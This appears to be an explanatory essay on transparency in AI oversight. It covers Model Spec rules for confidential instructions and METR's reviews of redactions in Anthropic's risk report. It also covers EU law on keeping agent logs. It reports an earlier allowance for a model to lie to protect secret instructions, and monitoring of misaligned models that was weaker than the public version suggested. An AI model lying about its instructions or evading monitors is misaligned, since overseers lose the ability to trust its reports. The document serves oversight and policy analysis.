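OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told the model to refuse rather than lie. In one example, the model has instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. "No" would be a lie and "Yes" would reveal the instruction, so the model should answer "Sorry, I can't help with that." When a hidden instruction changes the answer, the model should normally let the user know. If a developer has told it to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, it should explain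 that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres.

The rule had two weak points. The model was supposed to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions existed, unless it had explicit permission. As a last resort, it could lie if a question was designed so that refusing to answer would reveal the secret. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance in the October 2026 version around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

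Claude's constitution is stricter on this point. Claude may decline to reveal its system prompt, but it shouldn't deny having one. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly deliver a weaker result, though it needn't explain why.

A chatbot can reasonably refuse to confirm or deny that it is withholding something when a stranger questions it, but this is a poor policy for a record that an overseer relies on. The overseer has to know whether anything is missing. A note such as "I removed two items of health data" reveals little and lets the overseer know what to ask for.

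Occasionally, even a redaction mark reveals something. If the label `[DIAGNOSIS]` appears only in the records of patients who have a diagnosis, it shows who has one. One model's refusals in Otroshi Shahreza's tests similarly hinted at a mental-health diagnosis. Putting the same label in every patient's record, including those where the field is empty, prevents this leak.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

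Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a redacted public version and a more detailed private version. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's staff reviewed that part of the private version in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of the examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

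The public version had less detail than the private one and also gave a more favourable impression of the monitoring, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give the public a reduced copy. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a description of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But an outside reader couldn't have corrected for the difference, because a black bar doesn't show whether the text beneath it would make the company look better or worse.

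The public learned of the problem because an independent reviewer had read the fuller version and could publish a conclusion. How useful such a review is depends on its terms, which varied considerably during 2026.

| METR's work | What METR had access to | What the companies could remove | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, February to March | Internal models with their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence they didn't want disclosed; no editorial control | Nothing else important to the conclusions was redacted, except where noted |
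| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's private report only | Any part of the review, or all of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes |
| Review of the research-automation section, November | The private report and extensive other data | Non-public information | The review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

The October terms look the weakest, because Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Readers can tell from the review's publication that Anthropic didn't use its veto, but a vetoed review might have left no public trace.

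The November terms, set out in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), are better for readers. Anthropic could still remove confidential facts, but METR had the right to say so and to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the missing facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement covering all four companies. Such statements inform readers about removals from a whole document, much as a visible label marks where a single password was removed.

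The November review also shows how a public summary can lose uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version called the effect significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

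The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it did not say how close that estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. The factor matters because it bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and METR concluded that the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A company may want to keep detailed figures about its research private, but Anthropic would have revealed little more by writing "close to 2, and possibly above it".

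Brinsa is right that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence, but outside review of confidential records normally works this way. Readers have to judge the reviewer instead of the evidence, so they need to know what the reviewer saw, who paid for the work and what the company could change. METR had also received full documents before, when Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of an earlier report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) listed the extra material, including five passages of text, among its non-public evidence.

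### Keeping logs under European law

European law requires organisations to keep records of what some AI systems do, but also limits the personal data they can keep. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (*data minimisation*) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires (*storage limitation*).

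"High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding who gets public benefits. An agent that ranks applications for jobs on the ferries would normally qualify, while one that repairs the booking website probably wouldn't. The Act requires a log of relevant events but doesn't mention reasoning traces, so a company could arguably comply by recording only tool calls and their results. Such a log would satisfy the privacy rules more easily, but it would be much less useful to a monitor looking for an agent's intentions.

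The laws conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR, in turn, lets a company refuse to erase data it is legally required to keep. Neither law requires that everyone who works with the agent be able to read the log, so a sealed record with strict access rules can satisfy both.

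A company that wants to keep full records beyond the required period, for a year, needs a reason specific enough to satisfy a regulator. The possibility that something might turn up is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's seven-month-old incident is a better argument because it shows a specific kind of harm that a company found only by searching old records. The argument is stronger for sessions in which an agent had dangerous abilities or wide access than for routine ones.

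Replacing names with labels helps, but the GDPR still applies to the company's record while the company can reverse the labels. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The redacted copy may therefore not be personal data for an outside contractor who has no realistic way to identify the people behind the labels.

Commitments make it easier to delete data while keeping a reliable log. To delete a passenger's date of birth, the company can erase the entry and its random number and leave the commitment in the chain. The remaining entries can still be checked against the sealed value, and without the random number nobody can practically recover the date from the commitment.

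The AI Act's logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR already applies, so European companies have to justify the personal data they keep in agents' records, even though the AI Act doesn't yet require those records.
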